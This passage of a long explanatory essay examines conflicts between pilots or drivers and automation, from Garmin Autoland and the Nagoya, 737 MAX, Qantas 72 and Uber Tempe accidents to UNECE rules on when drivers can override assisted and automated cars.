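The decision to leave Autoland on is easiest to defend for the first few minutes. The pilots didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they were in cloud and ice over high ground. The aircraft was already under control. Taking over would have added work, and changes of control can cause accidents. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it reduces the chance of errors between person and machine. A reader of Niles's report added that withdrawing the emergency call could have confused controllers further, especially if the fault had got worse.

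Critics reply that two trained pilots should have been able to put on their masks, descend and explain the problem to controllers. They could have cancelled Autoland and used the ordinary autopilot instead of flying by hand, which would have restored their normal radio frequencies and let them respond to traffic and controllers' instructions. Autoland instead occupied a stretch of busy airspace and closed an airport, which affected people who had no say in the decision.

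A reader of Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* also objected to the route. The reader said the aircraft spent ten minutes at about 18,000 feet crossing the mountains with a depressurised cabin, when lower ground to the west would have allowed a quicker descent. If that is accurate, Autoland chose a poor route for anyone without oxygen. The route did less harm to a crew wearing masks, but they were also able to choose a better one.

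Leaving the system on at first seems reasonable, but the operator's reasons apply less well to leaving it on until the aircraft stopped. By the time the King Air was circling near the airport, the mountains were behind it and the crew had had time to assess the situation. They could have cancelled the automatic landing then, or at least taxied off the runway afterward. But the cause of the fault was still unknown, and a change of control close to the ground is also risky.

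The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Pickett (2023), a pilot who had tried Autoland in another King Air, asked, "Was I really PIC [pilot in command] after activation?" *ATM Consideration* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), similarly asks who is responsible for an aircraft's path when decisions move from controllers to an onboard system.

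Pilots had a similar argument about the parachute that Cirrus fits to its light aircraft. Some pilots were criticised by others for using it when they could conceivably have landed normally. Its use has since become normal, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. Autoland may become accepted in the same way, but pilots can cancel it at any moment, whereas they can't reverse a parachute deployment. Others can therefore question the decision to leave Autoland on at every stage of the flight.

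### One landing so far

After the landing, the FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, was collecting information to decide whether to open its own investigation. Neither appears to have published findings by December 2026. In June, a Garmin spokeswoman told AIN (*Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026) that the system had performed as expected and that the company was "learning from this event", but she didn't mention any specific change.

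In October, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one real-world activation. Autoland has therefore not yet landed an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated, the emergency it was designed for. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 250 of the more than 2,500 equipped aircraft were retrofitted with the system, as the King Air was.

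The Denver landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole sequence in real traffic after a real fault. It says almost nothing about how often the system would fail, because one success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Garmin had made some 800 automatic landings by January 2020, but even if all of them had succeeded, that would only put the failure rate below about one in 270. The landing also didn't test what happens when the pilots and the software disagree about where to go, because the software chose the airport the pilots were already flying to.

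More cases will probably come slowly. Judging by published fleet sizes, aircraft with the system have accumulated roughly 5,000 aircraft-years of service since 2020. If one activation per 5,000 aircraft-years is typical, a fleet of 2,500 would produce one about every two years.

Garmin may already have more useful evidence. It described the Denver landing as the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish" in an actual emergency, so pilots may have cancelled other activations. According to the British notice, the system notifies Garmin by satellite whenever it activates. Those records could show how often Autoland has started when nobody needed it, and how long pilots took to stop it.

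## Accidents in which pilots or drivers and automation conflicted

The pilots near Denver could have stopped Autoland with one press of a button. On 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, tried to override their autopilot by pushing on the control wheel. The harder they pushed, the further the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up. The aircraft stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

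### Nagoya, 1994

A pilot raises or lowers an airliner's nose with the elevators, surfaces hinged to the stabiliser, a small wing on the tail that can also tilt. Tilting the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control wheel is called trimming. The A300's stabiliser has about three times the area of its elevators, so the stabiliser overpowers them if the two oppose each other.

FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes an approach in which the first officer, flying by hand at about 1,000 feet, accidentally triggered go-around mode, which increased thrust. The captain noticed and said to disengage it. The first officer instead engaged the autopilot, which adopted the same mode, and pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the approach path. For about 30 seconds, the first officer held the elevators in position for descent while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to its limit for a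 climb.

In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the control column disconnected the autopilot. In the landing and go-around modes, the same push moved the elevators but the autopilot could keep trimming, so the crew could only partly override it. The first officer also tried the trim switch, but neither it nor the sound that normally warned of stabiliser movement worked while the autopilot was on.

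The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic stall protection system then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, was surprised by the force on the wheel, and tried to go around. The nose rose to about 53 degrees before the aircraft stalled.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve contributing factors. One is that the crew did not properly understand the mode change or the override, which the Japanese investigators blamed partly on the manufacturer's unclear manual. They recommended more training but doubted it would be enough, because people think less well under stress and rarely practise such functions.

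Airbus already knew of three similar conflicts, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, from which the crews had recovered. In the 1991 incident, an A310 at Moscow pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. Its crew went through four steep climbs believing the autopilot was still engaged. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing firmly on the control column. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed repair. After the crash, French and US regulators made it compulsory.

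The modification let pilots take control back from the autopilot by pushing on the wheel, which was what they were most likely to try. A pilot who pushes hard on the wheel for half a minute clearly no longer consents to the autopilot's control, whatever mode it is in.

### Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. To make it handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

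On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor reading 21 degrees too high. The *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after the pilots retracted the flaps. Each time they countered it with the electric trim switch, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later.

Pulling back on the control column normally stops nose-down electric trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS, an automatic trim system on the 737 MAX, was operating. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, the captain kept control by trimming the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down. After he handed over, the first officer's trim inputs were too small, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

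Two cutout switches would have stopped the electric trim, but the checklist that calls for them is for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously, and MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts. The crew were also dealing with a stall warning that shook the control column, set off by the same false data that triggered MCAS, and with instruments that showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual because it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it, and the FAA had agreed.

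Another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft on the previous flight. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what to do, and used the cutout switches after 12 activations. Their maintenance report mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking column, so the next crew did not benefit from their experience.

KNKT also explains how a single sensor passed the safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category that allows one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is one in ten million for "hazardous" failures and one in a billion for "catastrophic" ones. Boeing had recorded 25 false stall warnings, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, or about one in ten million. At that rate, one sensor easily met the limit for a major failure but would have had to be about 100 times more reliable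 to meet the limit for a catastrophic one.

The lower rating depended on pilots reacting correctly within seconds. With one sensor failure in ten million hours, crews would have to save the aircraft 99 times in 100 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. Three crews encountered the fault in airline service, and two lost the aircraft. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that 99% was very optimistic. Boeing's simulator tests had not included repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed.

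The other crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. By then, Boeing had reminded pilots about the cutout switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used them but could not turn the manual trim wheel they then had to rely on, probably because the aircraft's high speed put too much air load on the stabiliser. Electric trim was working again shortly before the final dive, and MCAS activated once more.

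Regulators grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates once per event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. It also added MCAS to the manuals and pilot training. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### Qantas 72, 2008

Having several sensors does not guarantee good data. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that nearly everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

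The computers accepted the faulty data because of a flaw in how they checked it. They normally averaged the angles of attack from sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor's. If a false spike arrived at that moment, the computers treated it as real. According to the ATSB, simulations reproduced the first dive by averaging a false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct value of 2.3. The result, about 26 degrees, would have meant the aircraft was stalling.

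The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft did the same thing less violently nearly three minutes later, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Both times, the captain then recovered normally.

The crew could have switched off the faulty air data, but had no good reason to. They were receiving stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false, and a stream of fault messages. One message concerned the navigation part of the unit, but no light indicated a fault in the air data part.

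Eight days later, Airbus issued a procedure for shutting down both halves of the unit. That December, another Qantas crew with the same fault used a version of it to turn off the air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The procedure may not have prevented an accident, since the unit had also failed for about half an hour in 2006 without affecting the controls. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that Airbus later removed the 1.2-second memory and added checks for inconsistent readings.

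Other design choices had limited the danger. The computers rejected any sensor that stayed wrong for more than one second, and below 500 feet the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely, and knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

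The protection that acted on Qantas 72 is typical of Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls. In "normal law", their usual operating state, the computers keep angle of attack, bank, pitch, speed and the load on the airframe within set limits whatever the pilot does with the sidestick, which is called hard protection. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft protection, in which the controls become heavier near a limit but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

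The Nagoya and 737 MAX crashes are not a fair test of Airbus's hard limits or Boeing's preference for letting pilots override automation. The A300 that crashed at Nagoya had older controls without the full set of hard limits, and the 737 has mostly conventional controls. Boeing also departed from its own preference when it disabled the control column's ability to interrupt MCAS.

Hard limits help a pilot who needs the aircraft's maximum performance. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back without stalling, while a pilot without that protection has to judge how far to pull. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators found that the protections let the captain hold the stick fully back without risking a stall. The same protections reduced the effect of the captain's commands just before touchdown,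 so the aircraft did not fully follow them even in a successful ditching.

Soft limits allow for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet out of control over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft. Airbus's hard limit is usually 2.5 g. Supporters of hard limits can reply that automatic bank protection might have kept the 747 from rolling into the dive.

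Hard protection also tends to disappear when the data are bad, which is when pilots may most need help. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a crew whose flight computers rejected unreliable air data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The startled pilot raised the nose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The details match Air France 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Pilots who rarely fly without stall protection may be poorly prepared to do so at night with unreliable instruments.

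In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up without a command from the pilots after its software used false readings from a faulty accelerometer.

How long an automated system can keep making an error may matter more than whether its limit is hard or soft. The computers on Qantas 72 blocked the pilot's inputs completely, but only for seconds, and everyone survived. MCAS let the pilots use the controls throughout, but it could repeat the same erroneous command until they could no longer correct it.

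### Germanwings 9525 and the pilot as the hazard

The pilots in the cases above were trying to land safely, but on 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the French investigators' final report (2016), the captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot locked the door, then set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot followed this setting, and the aircraft descended for about ten minutes.

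The steady descent did not trigger the hard limits because it was well within them. A ground-proximity alarm sounded near the end, but a warning does not help when the pilot wants to crash. Air traffic controllers could only call by radio, and the captain could not get through the cockpit door. Airlines had reinforced these doors after the attacks of September 2001, and a person inside could block the emergency code used to open them.

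European regulators quickly recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then in 2016 let airlines decide for themselves. The investigators' recommendations mostly concerned pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and the fear of losing income, which can discourage pilots from reporting illness. Neither the regulators' measures nor the investigators' recommendations changed who could override the aircraft.

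### Autopilots that lock out the cockpit

In 2006, Boeing received a US patent for an autopilot that people on board could not disengage once activated. It was meant for hijackings and could be started by the crew, by sensors or from the ground. After the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, then head of German air traffic control, suggested developing technology that would let people on the ground take over an airliner in an emergency.

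A narrower proposal is to give airliners the automatic ground collision avoidance used in fighters, but without an off switch. The system would only need to detect that the aircraft was about to hit a mountain, not judge the pilot's intentions. It could have kept the Germanwings flight clear of the Alps, but the co-pilot might then have shut down the engines or used up the fuel. A system that guaranteed a landing would have to control nearly everything on the aircraft.

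Automation that pilots cannot switch off makes faults more dangerous. Pilots need to be able to cut power to equipment that is on fire, and they cannot do this if the autopilot has a protected power supply. A radio link that lets the ground take over is a target for hackers, and the person on the ground could also be ill, mistaken or malicious. The cockpit door is a discouraging precedent, since a lock designed to keep attackers out also kept the captain out.

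The objection about faults is particularly strong because deliberate crashes are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one airline flight in 100 million ends in a deliberate crash, and that a lockout system would prevent them all. Suppose also that the system seized control by mistake as often as the A330's protection caused a dive because of false data, once in 28 million flight hours. If flights average 2.8 hours, that is once in ten million flights, so there would be ten false lockouts for every deliberate crash prevented. The system would prevent more crashes than it caused only if fewer than one in ten false lockouts ended in a crash.

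A failure rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, and a lockout might be more or less reliable than the A330's software. But the comparison shows that a lockout would have to be very reliable, because it would deliberately prevent pilots from regaining control as the Qantas captain did within seconds. Permanent lockout therefore looks hard to justify on present evidence. A system that takes over briefly to avoid terrain and then returns control is easier to defend, though it would give a pilot determined to crash another chance.

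### The Tempe test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo being used to test Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

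The system identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

The operator had a working brake pedal and steering wheel and was supposed to be watching the road, but had been looking at a phone. The safety board named this distraction as the probable cause, along with Uber's weak supervision and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent while monitoring automation. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one.

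The effect of the one-second delay can be estimated roughly with a simplified calculation, which is not the board's. When the car identified the danger, it was travelling at about 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Steady braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller because brakes take time to reach full force, but being unable to avoid the crash entirely was not a good reason for the system to brake more gently.

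Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so that the two would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Afterwards, Uber removed the delay, let Volvo's braking work alongside its own system, put a second operator back in the cars and monitored operators' attention.

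The delay might have been reasonable if someone was sure to be watching. Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the delay, but designed the system to give almost no warning until it was too late.

### Conditions that recur

The safety case in several of these accidents depended on a person reliably stepping in when the automation failed. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct unwanted trim, and Uber assumed that an operator would brake. KNKT points out that US certification rules leave human error out of the probability calculation even when the crew are the means of dealing with a failure. A designer who relies on a human override should have to estimate how often the override will fail, as with any sensor.

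Bad data caused the conflict in the MAX and Qantas accidents. Adding sensors, the usual remedy, helps but isn't enough. Both MAX crashes would probably have been prevented if the software had needed matching readings from two sensors before acting, but the Qantas A330 had three sensors and its computers still acted on bad data from one. The software also has to compare the readings every time it uses them, and stop acting if it can't determine which is right.

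What the automation was doing was often hidden. At Nagoya, the indicators of stabiliser position were outside the pilots' forward view, and Lion Air's pilots had not heard of MCAS. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, calls such automation "strong, silent, and wrong", a phrase from Dekker and Woods, and argues that designers should at least keep it from being silent, since they cannot eliminate every error.

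However, more alarms are not necessarily better. The Qantas and Lion Air crews received many, but none identified the function that was moving the aircraft. Lion Air's pilots would have learned far more from a plain message that automatic trim was lowering the nose because of a high angle of attack than from a shaking column. Pilots who approve a proposal without noticing its side effects, as in Olson and Sarter's experiment, lack information in much the same way.

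Resisting a machine also often did not disengage it. In 1993, the automation of an Air France 747 began a go-around as the pilots were landing in Tahiti. According to the FAA, the pilot held the thrust levers back, but one slipped and its engine went to full thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon, with only four minor injuries. As at Nagoya, the pilot could oppose the automation but had left it on. An override that lasts only as long as the person keeps pushing is risky because the person can tire or slip while the automation is still on.

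### Conflicts that never reach an accident report

Investigators rarely examine conflicts that end well, so accident reports can't show how often people and automation disagree or which of them is usually right. If stall protection corrects a pilot's input, or a pilot disconnects an autopilot that is flying the aircraft wrongly, there may be nothing to investigate. The three A300 and A310 recoveries before Nagoya were recorded, but nobody knows how many similar events were not. The Lion Air crew who regained control left the most useful details out of their report, and those details became widely known only because the next flight crashed.

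Accident reports can make either automation or pilots look less reliable than they are, because they omit the flights that the same automation saved and the many times pilots corrected a machine. The cause of a single crash can also be disputed. Olson blames the 1988 crash of an A320 at a French air show on flight limits that the pilot could neither understand nor override, but the official French inquiry blamed a pass that was too low and too slow, with the engines at idle and power added too late.

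Many airlines routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Those recordings could show how often pilots push against an engaged autopilot or reach a protection limit, including when nothing else goes wrong.

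## What road and aviation rules allow a controller to do

A driver-assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171 may not suppress the car's emergency braking. Uber had disabled its Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own test system was driving. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and covers SAE Level 2 systems, which steer and adjust speed continuously while the driver watches the road. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries use to approve car models before sale. The United States does not use these rules, and carmakers there certify their own cars.

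### Who starts a manoeuvre

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) divides manoeuvres, such as lane changes and turns, by who starts them. The driver commands a driver-initiated manoeuvre without any prompt from the car. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the manoeuvre and the driver must acknowledge it. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives the driver "sufficient notice to react" and then goes ahead. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a driver-confirmed manoeuvre is level 5, or management by consent. A system-initiated manoeuvre is level 6 if the driver has time to veto it, and closer to level 6.5 if not.

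When the car proposes a manoeuvre, it may not begin it unless the driver confirms, and silence counts as refusal. The car may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and it must give the driver enough time to answer.

The car must also check the situation again after the driver agrees. It may start the manoeuvre only if the path is clear, the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and the new lane is within the system's limits. It must predict that it will regain stable control afterwards and, in most cases, that it will finish before coming to a standstill. Traffic can change quickly in the meantime. A car approaching from behind 30 km/h faster gains about 42 metres in five seconds.

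The rules are stricter when the car, rather than the driver, initiates a manoeuvre. Designers must make the car follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it starts, but the car need not ensure that a manoeuvre the driver commands is legal. A lane change the driver commands may make an approaching vehicle decelerate at up to 3 m/s², whereas one the car proposes should normally not make that vehicle slow down at all.

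The regulation still leaves legal responsibility with the driver in every case, so a driver who approves a bad proposal answers for a decision the car largely made. Olson and Sarter's pilots often approved faulty proposals without noticing the fault, and the 2024 text doesn't require the car to check that the driver has looked at the lane before confirming.

### Overriding the car and failing to answer it

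The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. The driver overrides its speed control by braking or accelerating harder than it does, and its steering by turning the wheel. Overriding the steering may not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift a five-kilogram weight. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a torque of 9.5 newton metres, almost exactly the strongest resistance in Alzamili's soft protection. The limit applies to continuous assistance, so it doesn't show that the same force would be right for an emergency system.

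The system must also be off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver may turn it on. Drivers therefore renew their advance consent on every trip, which they don't do for emergency braking.

The car monitors the driver's hands and eyes while the system is active. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must alert them, and it must escalate the alert within another three. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of the escalation. This can take up to 18 seconds in total, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 650 metres. A driver whose eyes are on the road but whose hands are off the wheel may get up to 30 seconds.

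Regulation 171 relies on the risk mitigation function in UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment. This function steers and brakes the car to a safe stop when the driver is unresponsive. If the car's assistance system can propose or start lane changes, the function must also be able to move the car towards a slower lane or the emergency lane on a highway when that is safe.

Under Regulation 171, a driver who ignores a proposed lane change has refused it, but if a driver ignores repeated warnings, the car acts because the driver may be unable to drive. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the car's ability to recognise an unfit driver. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

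### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres without confirmation

The 2024 regulation named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section on their requirements blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the contracting countries later voted 41 to none to remove references to these manoeuvres from that version in case they were misinterpreted. The later 01 and 02 series of amendments added the detailed rules.

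| Version | Hands off the wheel | Manoeuvres started by the car |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | The car must ask for hands back within ten seconds at most | No detailed rules |
| 01 series, as proposed | Allowed on highways up to 130 km/h | Highways only, and not during hands-free driving |
| 02 series, adopted June 2026 | Allowed on motorways | Hands-free on motorways, hands-on on all types of road |

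UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation* (2024), which the countries amended before adopting, requires that the driver have time to reject a manoeuvre and an easy way to do so. If the driver rejects it, the car may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. The car also may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of having to ask the driver to look at the road.

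The proposal also tightens the rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres. The car should aim not to start one unless the driver has recently looked in a suitable direction. A glance at the target lane is much better evidence of informed consent than a button press, although a driver can look at an approaching car and still misjudge its speed.

Other changes give the driver's input less effect. Under the original text, a driver who brakes harder than the system ends its control of speed until they take a separate action to restore it. The proposal lets the system resume automatically if the braking reduces the speed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. Many drivers will find this convenient, but if someone braked because they disagreed with the car's speed, it may speed up again. Their braking then briefly corrects the system without withdrawing their consent to its control.

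The proposal lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires the car to react sooner when they look away. At 130 km/h, it must react after 3.5 seconds instead of five. Drivers lose access to the system for at least 30 minutes if the car has to bring itself to a stop or if they prompt three escalated warnings within half an hour.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body that votes on these rules, adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The main change lets a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, even in a city if the driver's hands are on the wheel, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Amendments that the forum adopted in March 2026 were due to take effect that October (GlobalAutoRegs,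 *WP.29*, 2026). A similar delay would bring the 02 series into force in about January 2027.

### What Norway and China asked

At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative asked much the same. According to the meeting report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting task force replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the wider working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

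That explains why the text kept changing, but it doesn't answer the question about safety. If earlier versions had no known defects, that could be because the systems were safe or because nobody had collected enough data to tell. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* shows that the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom had already asked for experience from existing systems a year earlier.

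Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but objected that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The safety council makes the related argument that the driver remains fully responsible while having less and less to do. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze), the council's automation specialist argues for prohibiting both features in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe.

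The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands after more than a year and a half of tests on tracks and public roads. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to resume steering at once. RDW argues that strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver-assistance systems and that using it correctly benefits road safety. However, RDW's explanation includes no crash rates, and critics doubt that drivers will use the system correctly.

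The experiments covered earlier support the critics' doubts about human supervision. But the critics haven't shown that hands-free cars crash more often, and a car that starts its own lane changes might be safer than a distracted driver who makes them unaided. The most useful evidence would compare crashes per kilometre on the same roads with and without the feature in use.

The dispute has continued over smaller extensions. In May 2026 the working party sent a supplement forward for a vote in November. It would also allow hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads. The conditions listed by GlobalAutoRegs include at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier or other separation from oncoming traffic, and no crossings at road level. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's expert said the concept didn't fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's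 expert asked what the safety benefit would be.

### Taking control back from an automated car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping, a Level 3 system. It applied only up to 60 km/h when countries adopted it in 2020, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its rules on handing back control are more specific than those for assistance systems.

The car must keep driving after it issues a transition demand, and must escalate the demand within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once if there is a severe failure. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² during the stop.

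For a foreseeable event such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. If the car waits ten seconds at a constant 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers who are awake, but not for one who is asleep, so the regulation requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. The car must detect at least two recent signs of this, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of a control. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

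The regulation allows the car to withhold control from a driver who isn't ready in some cases. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road. The driver can still override the system by steering hard enough to exceed a threshold meant to exclude accidental movements.

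Regulation 157 also permits hard protection, meaning that the car may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. But the driver may be steering towards one danger to avoid a worse one, as in Inagaki's petrol tanker example. Hard protection is easier to defend in a car that has been driving itself than in an ordinary car, because a driver who has just looked up from a film probably has less information about the traffic than the car's system has.

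### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the World Forum also adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, provisionally numbered 185. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation therefore can't come into force before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of those countries object.

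On 24 June, the forum established a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different approval system. China and the United States were among those that voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

The main standard requires the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers show this less through fixed pass-or-fail tests than through a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and through monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes this approach and mentions late changes to the fallback requirements.

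Fallback is what happens when the system can't continue. Some systems may hand control to a "fallback user", a person who is ready to drive. A vehicle without one must reach a safer state by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that, in a table, one late draft replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase is more accurate for a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane, because the risk is lower than before but not necessarily minimal.

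The forum amended about 90 existing regulations at the same time, partly to accommodate vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in such a vehicle can override it by steering or braking, so permission has to come from the passenger's choice to ride and from the authority that approved the vehicle. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also calls on regulators to define the fallback user's role clearly and to take the demands of that role seriously.

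Control may also pass to someone outside the vehicle. An April 2026 working paper from the United Kingdom, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how automated vehicles should respond to police and others directing traffic. The manufacturer could arrange remote intervention or let the officer drive. Rules for driverless vehicles therefore must specify who outside the vehicle may take control, as well as whether the occupant can.

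### How the Vienna Convention changed

These rules had to fit the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries' traffic laws follow. It requires that every moving vehicle have a driver and that every driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Read literally, these requirements prohibit driverless cars and hardly ever allow a car to ignore its driver.

A treaty amendment that took effect in March 2016 gave driver-assistance systems two ways to meet the driver-control duty. A system complies if it conforms to the international technical rules for vehicles, such as the UN regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore doesn't require every approved system to have an override. Whether one is required depends on the technical rules.

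Under a further amendment, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver is met while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical rules and the country's own laws on its use. This applies only within that country's territory, so a car that can lawfully drive itself up to a border may need a human driver on the other side.

### The US requirement to stop impaired drivers

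The US Congress has gone further towards letting a car overrule its driver. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 calls for a safety standard requiring new passenger vehicles to have impaired-driving prevention technology. The system may "passively monitor the performance of a driver" for signs of impairment, passively measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is over the limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

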